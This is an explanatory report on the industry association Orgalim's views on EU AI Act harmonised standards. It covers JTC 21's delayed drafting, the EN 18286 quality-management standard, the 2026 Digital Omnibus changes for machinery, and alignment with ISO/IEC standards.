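# Orgalim on harmonised standards for the EU AI Act

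## How AI Act standards work and what Orgalim's interest in them is

Orgalim is the Brussels association for Europe's mechanical engineering, electrical engineering, electronics, ICT and metal technology industries. Many of its members' products fall under EU safety law. Those that contain artificial intelligence can also fall under the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act places its strictest product requirements on high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, as with some biometric identification, or because it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device.

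Articles 9 to 15 state these requirements broadly. Article 15, for example, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" without giving a figure. The technical detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies draft at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Following a standard is voluntary, but it gives a company a legal advantage that is hard to get any other way. Orgalim's members therefore have an interest in what the AI standards contain and when they arrive.

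### From legal requirement to presumption of conformity

The AI Act follows the New Legislative Framework (NLF), the model the EU has used for product law since 2008. Under this model, legislation sets essential requirements and standards supply the technical detail.

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, the trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026) give the example of a forklift truck whose AI detects an imminent collision and applies the emergency brake. If the AI does this with a camera that recognises people, it is a safety component, because its purpose is to prevent injury. It is also high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act if product law requires an outside body to assess the product, as we assume here. Since July 2026, the Act's requirements have applied to such machines through machinery law rather than directly, as explained below, but the steps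 are much the same.

Without a standard, the maker has to work out what the law demands. It must decide how often the camera may miss a person, in what light and at what distance, choose tests that measure this, and defend both the threshold and the tests to whoever assesses the truck. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, point out that every company would have to devise its own way to prove compliance, and assessors would struggle to compare one company's evidence with another's.

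A maker that uses a harmonised standard follows the relevant clauses, documents that it has done so and refers to the standard. Authorities then presume that the truck meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Article 40 of the AI Act grants this presumption of conformity for high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission, it shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the product's conformity has to disprove it. The maker must still comply with the law, and it must show compliance by other means for any requirement the standard does not cover.

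Even a finished, technically sound standard gives the maker a presumption of conformity only after citation, when the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal of the EU.

### The Commission's request

The process begins with a standardisation request, the Commission's formal order for standards. The Commission issued the first one for AI in May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal, as Implementing Decision C(2023)3215 (M/593). In June 2025 it repealed that decision and replaced it with C(2025)3871 (M/613), which fits the Act's final wording. The scope stayed the same, but the Commission moved the deadline to 31 August 2025, which the standards bodies also missed.

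The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) lists ten subjects. The right-hand column below applies each one to the forklift.

| Subject | AI Act provision | What it could mean for the forklift |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Article 9 | Estimating how likely a missed person is and how severe the injury would be |
| Governance and quality of datasets | Article 10 | Training images that show people crouching, carrying boxes or half hidden |
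| Logging | Article 12 | A record of what the system detected and when it braked |
| Transparency and information | Article 13 | Telling the warehouse where the camera is unreliable |
| Human oversight | Article 14 | A way for the driver to notice a failure and take over |
| Accuracy | Article 15(3) | A measured and declared detection rate |
| Robustness | Article 15(4) | Stable performance in dust or glare |
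| Cybersecurity | Article 15(5) | Resistance to tampering with the model or its inputs |
| Quality management, including monitoring after sale | Article 17 | The maker's procedures for design, testing and handling incidents |
| Conformity assessment | Article 43 | Procedures for checks by the maker or by an outside body |

Technical documentation (Article 11) has no standard of its own. The Commission wants the other standards to cover it, especially the one on quality management.

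Some of the general conditions in the request matter a great deal to makers of regulated products. The AI standards must be consistent with the existing standards for those products and complement them. They must take account of the costs to small and medium-sized companies. They should also reflect the "state of the art", which the Commission defines as accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research. Machine builders are familiar with these conditions, but less so with the demand that standards reduce risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety.

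The standards are mainly horizontal, meaning that they apply across sectors. The Commission allows sector-specific content but seldom requires it. Bisconti and Galisai see this as a structural limit, because an error rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. A general standard can specify how the forklift's maker should select, measure and declare a detection rate, but probably not which rate is good enough for a warehouse. Bisconti and Galisai would leave that to sectoral profiles built on the general standards. EU legislators have since moved partway in this direction with a July 2026 amendment that obliges the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product law together.

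### JTC 21 and the route to citation

EU law recognises three organisations for drafting European standards: CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The Commission addressed the AI request to CEN and CENELEC, which had set up a joint technical committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Its experts come from industry, academia and civil society and join through their national standards bodies. Danish Standards runs the secretariat, according to the front page of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025).

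Working groups draft the technical text. According to the German standards body DIN (2026), Working Group 2, "Operational aspects", is responsible for the quality management standard. DIN also has its own committee that follows the project. Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as "European Counsellors". They do not draft, but they can warn early if a text starts to diverge from the Act.

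The wording of a draft has legal consequences, because "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation. Each standard also needs an Annex Z, a table that links its clauses to the legal requirements they cover and identifies any relevant requirements left uncovered. According to Bisconti and Galisai, independent consultants appointed by the Commission examine the annex, and the text then goes to the national standards bodies for an enquiry and a formal vote. Finally, the Commission makes its own assessment and, as it explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, adopts a decision to publish the reference only if that assessment is positive.

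One AI standard, EN 18286, is known to have completed the whole process. It sets out a quality management system for providers of AI systems and corresponds to Article 17. JTC 21 had a draft in October 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), CEN and CENELEC adopted the final version on 12 July 2026 and the citation took effect on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard in support of the Act, part of a wider suite and not specific to any sector. For the forklift's maker it is a modest start, because it covers how the company organises its work but not how well the camera must perform.

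### What changed for machinery in 2026

The original AI Act would have applied Articles 9 to 15 directly to the forklift's AI, alongside machinery law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to products covered by Section B. These include the classification rule in Article 6(1) but not Articles 9 to 15.

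The AI Act's main requirements no longer bind machine builders directly, but the Commission must add matching requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Until machinery law has its own AI standards, machine builders can use cited AI Act standards to obtain the presumption of conformity under the Machinery Regulation, so JTC 21's work still matters to them.

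The Machinery Regulation itself applies from 20 January 2027 and requires machines to be safe whether or not standards exist. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards in the meantime, and to consider the state of science and technology as well if they want to avoid liability. The forklift's maker can adopt EN 18286 today, but the new AI requirements are not yet in Annex III, so the presumption of conformity would cover almost nothing.

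Ståhl and Romani call this a two-year limbo, and argue that standards cannot create protections that the legislation does not guarantee. They are right about the law. But the gap is smaller than it sounds, because the same amendment also postponed the high-risk rules for AI in all other regulated products to 2 August 2028. Machinery falls behind only if the Commission is late or writes weaker requirements. EUROGIP, in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), sees the change as reorganising the obligations, and likewise thinks its effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

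### Orgalim's stake

In April 2021 Orgalim counted 46 member associations in 22 countries. By its own figures they represented more than 770,000 companies with 11 million direct employees.

Orgalim's support for the NLF extends beyond AI. In a position paper on EU product law, Boledi (2022), in *Internal Market*, called the framework a success story for the single market and the best tool for it. Orgalim wanted changes only where the need was clear and had been weighed against the disruption they would cause. A company that has built its design process, test laboratory and paperwork around one model of law does not want a second model for the same machine. The NLF also offers several ways to prove conformity, from checks by the manufacturer to full assessment by an outside body, and the manufacturer's own checks are usually cheaper.

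Here standards affect costs directly. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. For products still in Section A of Annex I, the AI Act keeps that option only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications (technical requirements that the Commission adopts itself) covering all the requirements for high-risk systems. A single missing standard can therefore mean that the manufacturer has to pay for outside assessment. This rule no longer applies to the forklift, but lifts and radio equipment, for example, remain in Section A.

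Orgalim published *European Regulation on Artificial Intelligence* on 21 April 2021, within hours of the Commission's proposal. It supported the aim of trustworthy AI and the risk-based approach, and welcomed regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test systems under supervision. It found the proposal too rigid for such a new technology and the definition of AI unclear, and wanted assurance that industrial AI would not count as high-risk. It also objected to third-party certification, which it said adds significant costs with "no evidence" of higher safety than self-certification, though it cited no evidence that self-certification is as safe. The paper did not mention standards.

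On 9 March 2022, Orgalim published a longer paper with proposed amendments to the Act. Orgalim (2022) argued that parts of Articles 9 to 15 were disproportionate and that existing product law, particularly machinery law, already dealt with the risks they address. A machine builder must analyse all the risks of a machine, including those that come from AI, and reduce them as far as the state of the art allows. Orgalim also wanted AI in a product to count as high-risk only if it was the product's sole safety component and its behaviour evolved. Under this proposal, AI used for collision detection in a forklift would not have counted as high-risk if the forklift also had a conventional collision sensor.

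EU legislators did not accept that test. Under the current definition, a component qualifies if it has a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. In the 2026 amendment they also rejected the charge of duplication, reasoning that the Act deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable model behaviour. The Act's logging requirement does add something to a general duty to analyse risks. In Ståhl and Romani's example, the brake fails to engage, and nobody can tell afterwards whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. A good risk analysis before sale might have made the failure less likely, but it would not by itself have left a record of what the system detected that day. Orgalim's case is stronger where the Act requires a second risk or quality management system alongside one the company already runs, although the Act allows companies to merge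 the two.

Orgalim has published papers on the AI Act, common specifications and the European standardisation system. No paper specifically on the AI standardisation request or JTC 21 was found, but one may exist. Orgalim's views on AI standards therefore have to be drawn from its 2021 statement and 2022 amendments on the AI Act, and from its papers on EU product standards in general. Those general papers contain most of what it has said about deadlines, drafting and the Commission's powers, and applying them to JTC 21 is an inference, though usually a safe one.

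## Late standards and Orgalim's proposals for speeding them up

CEN and CENELEC have missed both deadlines the Commission set for the AI standards. Orgalim has proposed changes to how the EU produces standards in general, and has joined other industry groups in asking the EU to postpone the AI Act's own dates.

### Two missed deadlines

The Commission's first request, in May 2023, gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025. In September 2024 they reported significant delays. The replacement request of 23 June 2025 moved the deadline to 31 August 2025, which was only ten weeks away and never realistic. In September 2025 JTC 21 presented its timetable to EU governments, in slides circulated as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). It expected to start public consultation on the first mature drafts at the end of 2025 and to deliver the first standards in the second half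 of 2026. The slides also give the new deadline as August 2026, a year later than in the Commission's decision.

JTC 21 attributed the delay partly to the standards being technically complex and the first of their kind. It also has to reach consensus among companies, researchers, consumers and NGOs from more than 20 countries, and many of its experts were new to drafting standards.

### The shortcuts of October 2025

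On 14–16 October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional and temporary package, meant to make the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. It changed two steps:

- **Drafting.** The boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups then receive these drafts for information and final comments.
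- **Voting.** If the public enquiry on a draft has a positive outcome, CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote. JTC 21 deals with the comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, which it starts preparing immediately after publication.

The enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders. Skipping the formal vote saves about eight weeks, but a standard can then take legal effect before its drafters have dealt with the objections to it, and companies may have to prepare for a second version soon after the first. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more transparency in the development of AI standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

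EN 18286, the quality management standard, seems to have gone through a formal vote. Its catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists an approval vote that closed on 11 June 2026, a month before adoption. The Commission cited the standard through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which Digital Policy Alert says was published in the Official Journal on 14 October. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

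EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updated on 21 October 2026, lists one published standard and describes the rest as still under development. An enquiry normally takes 12 weeks, so any draft that had not entered enquiry by early October will probably miss the end-of-year target. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027. If standards are still missing then, the Commission will presumably have to extend the request, as it did when it replaced the 2023 one.

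### Where the time goes

Orgalim's *From delay to delivery*, published on 17 December 2025, covers the whole EU system of about 3,600 harmonised standards and hardly mentions AI. Its central figure, from a 2024 evaluation of the EU's standardisation law, Regulation 1025/2012, is the average of 6.1 years between the start of work on a standardisation request and the citation of the finished standard. Drafting the standard takes only about half of that time. The rest goes on writing the request and on citation, and the Commission has the central role in both.

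Drafting takes about three years on average, but the first AI request allowed less than two. EN 18286 took 3.1 years from the request to adoption, which is close to the average, so it was late mainly because the deadline was short.

The total time is harder to compare, because Orgalim's average starts when the Commission begins to write a request. EN 18286 took 3.4 years from the adoption of the request to citation, which excludes the time spent writing the request. But the request was based on the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published on 21 April 2021. Even if officials began to write the request that same day, the total was 5.5 years, so EN 18286 was faster than average on any plausible count. Counted from the same date, the remaining AI standards would reach 6.1 years in late May 2027.

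Orgalim's diagnosis may fit AI standards less well than it fits the system as a whole. The Commission cited EN 18286 three months after the standard was adopted, and drafting took more than nine-tenths of the time after the request. The Commission accounts for close to half of the total time only if it spent most of the two years before May 2023 writing the request.

### What Orgalim would change

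Orgalim wants a single "process owner" for requests and citations. This could be a European agency or a central office within the Commission, similar to the AI Office, which oversees parts of the AI Act. The process owner would draft and manage requests and coordinate everyone's contributions. It could also judge how far a finished standard fulfils the request, but it would have no power to write technical requirements. Orgalim expects the greatest benefit where several Commission departments are involved, which is likely for AI in machinery.

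Under Orgalim's proposals, the Commission would have 9 to 12 months to draft a request. Orgalim also wants a binding deadline for citation, but does not propose a figure. If the Commission ran late, it would have to give concrete reasons and set a new date. The AI case only weakly supports this remedy. The Commission signalled in February 2024 that it would revise its first request, and took 16 months to do so. However, it needed the final text of the Act, which came out in July 2024, and it finished just over 11 months after that. JTC 21 kept working in the meantime.

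Orgalim also proposes starting standards work from the draft law, under a preliminary request. The Commission did this for AI, issuing its first request 14 months before the Act was published, and JTC 21 had existed since 2021. The standards were still late, and the Commission had to replace the request once the law was final. The standards would probably have been even later without the early start, but starting early does not make up for a deadline that is a year too short.

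Legal checks also cause delays. In 2016 the EU Court of Justice ruled in *James Elliott*, an Irish dispute over building material, that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has cited it, so the Court can interpret it. This gave the Commission a reason to examine standards more like legislation. Orgalim says the case led to legal requirements that are hard for standards to meet, which can delay their publication.

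Orgalim wants the Commission to make better use of the outside consultants who assess drafts. At present, a committee must request a consultant's participation five weeks in advance. Consultants point out clauses that do not meet the legal requirements, but do not give wider feedback. Orgalim wants them to join earlier, attend more meetings and give advice. It also wants the same consultant to stay with a standard throughout, with at most one replacement. JTC 21 already gets some of this support from the Commission officials who attend its meetings.

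For the drafting stage, Orgalim puts figures on the time that shorter procedures could save:

| Step | Current length | Orgalim's proposal | Maximum saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on starting a new standard | 8 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Public enquiry | 12 weeks | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Formal vote | 8 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Translation during drafting | Up to 8 weeks | None | 8 weeks |

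Together, these changes would save 20 weeks. That is 6% of the 6.1-year average (about 318 weeks), or about 13% of the half spent on drafting, and it would bring the average down to 5.7 years. Orgalim would leave the changes to the standards bodies and keep them out of the Regulation, so that the process can adapt.

The effect would be much larger if the Commission also worked faster. Three years of drafting minus 20 weeks, plus 12 months for the request and three months for citation, as with EN 18286, comes to about 3.9 years. This rough estimate depends on the Commission keeping to its deadlines, but it shows that most of the possible saving would come from the Commission's half of the process, as Orgalim argues.

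For urgent cases, Orgalim suggests temporary substitutes. The standards bodies could issue Technical Specifications, which are quicker to produce, and later replace them with full standards. If legal problems delay a standard's publication, the technical committee could list existing European or international standards that reflect the state of the art. The sector's market surveillance authorities would then endorse the list as a "good enough" temporary alternative. Orgalim prefers this to common specifications. For AI, such a list might be short, given that JTC 21 calls its standards the first of their kind.

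Orgalim also wants to make it easier to amend part of a standard without reopening the rest. It cites anecdotal cases in which updating a harmonised standard to the latest international version took up to ten years. The shortcuts of October 2025 make this proposal more relevant to AI, because if JTC 21 leaves comments to be addressed in the next version of a standard, companies will need that version quickly.

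### Deadlines for the Commission, no penalties for drafters

Orgalim wants binding deadlines for the Commission but "strongly objects" to penalties for late standards. It argues that penalties would favour speed over quality and consensus, and that drafting is often tied to work on international standards.

The two positions are more consistent than they look. Orgalim does not propose penalties for the Commission either, only a duty to explain delays and set new dates. CEN and CENELEC already have similar duties under the 2025 AI request. They must report every three months, give the Commission access to their project plan and warn it promptly if they need more time. Commission officials can write a request or check a text on instruction, whereas volunteer experts have to reach agreement, and a fine on CEN would not necessarily help them do so.

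Still, deadlines without consequences did little to speed up the AI standards. CEN and CENELEC missed the first and second deadlines, and adopted their shortcuts less than ten months before the high-risk rules were due to apply. The law's approaching dates probably put more pressure on them than the deadlines in the standardisation request. The Commission can also threaten to adopt common specifications, a fallback that EPRS (2026) describes as increasingly common in product legislation.

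The Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation on 7 October 2026. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), it would set clearer deadlines for the standards that the Commission requests and allow interim deliverables to support conformity while full standards are in development. The Commission expects the average development time to fall from six years to four. The interim deliverables resemble Orgalim's Technical Specifications. But the deadlines seem to apply mainly to the drafters, and EUbusiness lists no penalties for late drafting or time limits for the Commission's own steps.

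At a hearing in March 2026, a Commission official said that the Commission and the standards bodies share responsibility for speed, according to highlights from the EESC (2026), the EU's advisory committee of employers, workers and civil society. The proposal would also let other standards organisations contribute to technical work in urgent or highly specialised cases. Orgalim accepts this if the contributions go through the three European standards bodies. The Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal, so it is unlikely to speed up the first AI standards.

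### Postponing the law

Orgalim would prefer EU legislators to set realistic dates from the start. In its paper on the planned European Product Act, a reform of EU product law, Orgalim asks for a "plausibility check" before the Commission proposes a law. The check would cover the time needed to develop standards and apply them in products, and the capacity of the bodies that certify products. The AI Act's dates were already set, so giving companies more time required changing them.

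In October 2025, before the Commission published its proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI, Orgalim's *Simplification Recommendations for the Digital Omnibus* (Stirbat and Guerzoni, 2025) called for simpler digital rules that would keep a high level of data protection and cybersecurity. The proposal came out in November, and the next day Orgalim said in a statement, *EU Digital Package Falls Short for EU's Tech Manufacturers*, that the changes to the AI Act were "nowhere near" what manufacturers needed. It repeated this on 13 January 2026 in *Data & AI Omnibuses* (2026) and warned that some of the proposals could create more uncertainty. Neither statement mentions the Act's dates or its late standards.

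Orgalim supported a postponement on 12 March 2026, when it signed DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) with almost 50 other associations. The signatories called on the Parliament and the Council to ask the Commission for a separate proposal that would only postpone the AI Act's deadlines, and to adopt it quickly. Their model was the EU's sustainability omnibus, where the Parliament approved a similar delay in April 2025, less than two months after the Commission proposed it. They also wanted to move products already covered by sectoral safety law from Section A to Section B of Annex I.

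Their argument was more about cost and double regulation than about missing standards. They cited a Commission estimate that a small or medium-sized company developing a high-risk system could face initial costs of up to €319,000, and up to €150,000 a year after that.

The signatories got the delay, though not through a separate proposal. Regulation 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk rules were due to apply. The rules for systems that are high-risk because of their use now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. According to the recitals, the delayed standards were one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected.

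Industry got only part of the move to Section B that it wanted. Machinery moved, but products such as lifts and radio equipment stayed in Section A. For these, the Commission can limit individual AI Act requirements where sectoral law already gives equivalent protection.

If CEN and CENELEC finish the remaining standards by the end of 2026 and citation again takes three months, companies will have about eight months to apply them before the first new date, and 16 months before the second. Orgalim insists on adequate transition periods, so if the standards are delayed further, there could be new calls to postpone these dates.

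Trade unions object more to the treatment of machinery than to the new dates. Ståhl and Romani, writing in Social Europe for the European Trade Union Confederation, attribute the change to sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry and argue that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication. They fear that the Commission will weaken the safeguards when it transfers them to machinery law. They want the Commission to act well before August 2028, with a clear timetable and milestones. Orgalim asks the Commission for something similar in standardisation, although the unions' aim is to protect workers.

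Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that other civil society groups urged EU leaders in November to back full enforcement of the Act. The law could have applied without the standards, because their use is voluntary. The case for waiting is strongest where a missing standard forces a manufacturer to pay for outside assessment, as it can for products in Section A. But the delay also covers companies that do not face this cost, and it leaves people affected by their systems without the Act's high-risk protections for longer.

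## International standards and who does the drafting

Orgalim's members sell machines and electronics around the world, so they care whether a European standard matches the one their other customers use. International standards come mainly from ISO and, for electrical technology, the IEC, which run a joint subcommittee on AI called SC 42. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022), CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 to support SC 42's work. But JTC 21 now writes its own standards for most of the AI Act's requirements.

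### How an international standard becomes a European one

The Vienna Agreement governs technical cooperation between ISO and CEN, and the Frankfurt Agreement does the same for the IEC and CENELEC. CEN or CENELEC can put a finished international standard to a vote of its own members, or the international and European bodies can develop a text together and vote on it in parallel. The European version may reproduce the international text or amend it. National standards bodies then have to adopt the European version and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

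The result is a European standard, but it gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission has assessed and cited it. International committees do not draft standards to meet EU law, so a text that works for engineers internationally can still fail that assessment.

"International first" means using an international standard where a suitable one exists and writing a European one only where none does. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes the agreements in its report *Bias baked in* (2025) as giving priority to ISO "provided that international standards meet European legislative and market requirements". The report also cites CEN-CENELEC figures from December 2023, when 35% of CEN's standards were direct adoptions from ISO and 81% of CENELEC's came from the IEC.

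### Orgalim's case for alignment

In its December 2025 paper on the standards system, Orgalim calls alignment "of the utmost importance" for large and small companies that trade internationally. A forklift maker that can use the same standard in Europe and Japan can design the truck once and use much of its test evidence in both markets. Orgalim adds that alignment helps products work together and removes trade barriers, and that international standards reflect the state of the art. The two agreements also give Europe a special status in ISO and the IEC, which helps European experts get their requirements into standards that competitors elsewhere will use.

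Orgalim also worries that European committees would lose experts if European standards separated from international ones, because it expects companies to shift their attention to the global committees. A joint industry statement had already warned against such decoupling in 2023.

Orgalim concedes that "international first" may not always apply to harmonised standards. But it complains that burdensome requirements make it extremely difficult to start from an international text even when that would make sense.

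The evidence on both sides is thin, as Orgalim partly admits. It says that harmonised standards "very often" originate in ISO or IEC texts, but also that the EU has no proper system for recording where they come from. The CEN-CENELEC percentages cover all European standards, most of which are not harmonised. Orgalim wants a publicly funded research project to develop a way of tracking where harmonised standards originate, how closely they match international ones, and how many European standards later become international. This information would be worth having before anyone decides to decouple, because without it neither Orgalim nor anyone else can say how much harm decoupling would do.

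### Whose risks the AI standards manage

Shortly after the AI Act became law, the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) set out what the new standards would need to contain. According to the JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act is meant to protect individuals' health, safety and fundamental rights.

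The difference starts with the definition of risk, which in the Act combines the probability of harm with its severity. ISO's general definition is the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be good or bad. Suppose the forklift's camera sometimes misses a crouching worker, and a more sensitive setting would make the truck brake too often. A maker that thinks only of its own objectives could weigh expected injury claims against lost sales. Under the Act, the injury counts whatever it costs the maker. An expert active in both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that the ISO/IEC definition would have let companies balance profit against human rights.

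The JRC did not dismiss the international work altogether:

| Subject | The JRC's view of ISO/IEC work |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Takes a very different approach to risk and often focuses on the organisation using AI |
| Datasets | Leaves gaps, such as linking data measures to the risks identified for people |
| Transparency | A planned taxonomy could be a solid foundation if it covers risks to individuals and society |
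| Robustness | Covers some techniques for certain types of AI, which European standards can build on |
| Cybersecurity | Some existing controls in the ISO/IEC 27000 family apply to AI |

The JRC also found that international standards did not address many modern systems, such as those based on generative AI. It pointed out that documents containing only recommendations cannot give the presumption of conformity. The same unnamed expert blamed tech lobbying for the shortage of firm requirements in ISO/IEC standards, because requirements cost companies money.

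### ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI. Some people in JTC 21 wanted to use it as the quality management standard for Article 17 of the Act. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's expert, the push came from the US and from Big Tech. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard in SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for the item.

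The European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, it gave two reasons: the standard uses a different concept of risk from the Act, and its management system has a different overall objective. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time of the dispute, explained the second reason to Corporate Europe Observatory, saying that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, while the Act deals with products.

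Suppose the forklift's maker already follows ISO/IEC 42001. It has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, reviews its risks and assesses how its AI affects people, including the warehouse worker. But ISO/IEC 42001 does not tie this work to what the Act requires of a particular product, and following it does not give the maker the presumption of conformity that EN 18286 gives. EN 18286 is built around Article 17 and its procedures for testing, monitoring after sale and incidents.

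JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the subject line by line and diverge from international standards only where it had to. Corporate Europe Observatory says the dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year. If the whole delay fell within the 3.1 years that EN 18286 took, it could account for about a third of that time.

Orgalim's point about cost still applies. A maker whose overseas customers ask for ISO/IEC 42001 now has to satisfy two standards, although a single management system can probably serve both. But writing EN 18286 did not breach "international first", because under that principle international standards take priority only if they meet European legal requirements.

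Broadly, JTC 21 adopts international texts for vocabulary and methods and writes the standards for the legal requirements itself. A standard's number usually shows its origin. EN ISO/IEC 22989, on AI concepts and terminology, and EN ISO/IEC 23053, on machine learning systems, are adopted international texts. So is a technical specification on unwanted bias in classification and regression tasks, listed in iTeh's catalogue *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*. European texts, which have no ISO/IEC in their number, include EN 18286 and the drafts on risk management (prEN 18228), datasets (prEN 18284) and cybersecurity (prEN 18282).

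In autumn 2024, more than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing had a high or very high similarity to ISO/IEC standards, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The delivery calendar in the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) includes assumptions about when supporting ISO/IEC standards will be ready, so delays in the international committees could still hold up the European work.

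### Free access after the Right to Know judgment

Standards bodies fund part of their work by selling their standards. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of several harmonised standards, and it refused. On 5 March 2024 the EU Court of Justice ruled in their favour in case C-588/21 P. The Court again treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, as the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* notes. This time it also found an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

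Others soon tried to use the ruling. A decision by the European Commission (2025) deals with a lawyer's request for a list of standards, submitted on 31 May 2024, less than three months after the judgment.

The Commission thinks the judgment covers only standards it has cited, since drafts have no legal effect. On that reading, it now has to disclose EN 18286 on request.

Orgalim accepts free access to the "legally relevant content" of standards but wants a sustainable way to pay for it. ISO and the IEC hold the copyright in the original text of many European standards. If nobody compensates them, Orgalim fears a "stark separation" between harmonised and international standards that would isolate the single market. It says the New Legislative Framework could collapse in the worst case. Orgalim calls the cost an investment in European competitiveness but does not say who should pay it.

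The fear of a split is plausible, because ISO and the IEC have little reason to license texts that Europe then gives away. The risk is more serious for electrical products, where most standards come from the IEC, than for AI, where JTC 21 writes the main texts itself. On the cost of the system, Orgalim cites a Commission estimate that industry experts contributed about €1 billion a year to standards work between 2013 and 2015. But companies are not paid for their experts' time from sales of standards, so free access mainly threatens the income of the standards bodies.

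### Orgalim's own part in the work

Orgalim says that standards depend on voluntary contributions from experts, mainly from industry, and that Europe faces a generational challenge in replacing its longest-serving experts. It wants tax incentives for companies that take part, coordinated at EU level to avoid conflicting policies. It also wants national governments and the EU to provide more funding for small and medium-sized companies and for experts who work on European or ISO/IEC projects.

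Funding for smaller companies is easier to defend than a tax incentive open to all companies. The EU already gives grants to four organisations that represent small companies, consumers, environmental interests and workers in standards work. According to the Commission's figures, these grants average about €4.2 million a year in total, across all subjects and not just AI. That is about 0.4% of the €1 billion that Orgalim cites for industry. The figures cover different years, and the grants are not these groups' only resources, but the tax incentive would mostly help the side that already has more.

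Orgalim also has links to EU policy on standards. The European Commission created the High-Level Forum on European Standardisation in September 2022 through its decision *Setting up the group of experts ‘High-Level Forum on European Standardisation’* (2022). KAN, a German occupational safety body, reports in its notice *European Commission decision setting up a high-level expert group on standardization* that the Forum advises the Commission on standards policy and has up to 60 members. Orgalim relies on the report of the Forum's Work Stream 4, on alignment between European and international standards, and introduces some of the report's findings with "we have identified". This wording suggests that Orgalim took part, but its paper does not describe its role.

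There is no evidence that Orgalim has a formal place in JTC 21. CEN-CENELEC offer outside organisations several kinds of cooperation status, including liaison organisation. DIGITAL SME, an association of small digital companies, has this status in JTC 21, so it can attend meetings, see working documents and propose texts, but it cannot vote. Orgalim's paper mentions no such arrangement. Experts from Orgalim's members' companies may well take part, but they would join through national standards bodies and would not represent Orgalim.

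### Who sits in JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory built its own, mainly by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. It added people whom others described as members, and a few from sources such as conference pages. It found 143:

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
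| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for US corporations, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. More than half worked for European companies, but most of those companies had only one representative. Large multinationals can also join several national bodies at once, which hold the votes. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) puts the corporate share of the national AI committees at 56% in France, 50% in the UK and 58% in the Netherlands.

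The count is incomplete. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (January 2025), the European Commission said that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to expect bias in who reports their membership online, which seems optimistic because consultants have a commercial reason to advertise theirs. Still, the Commission acknowledged in the same response that industry made up the majority.

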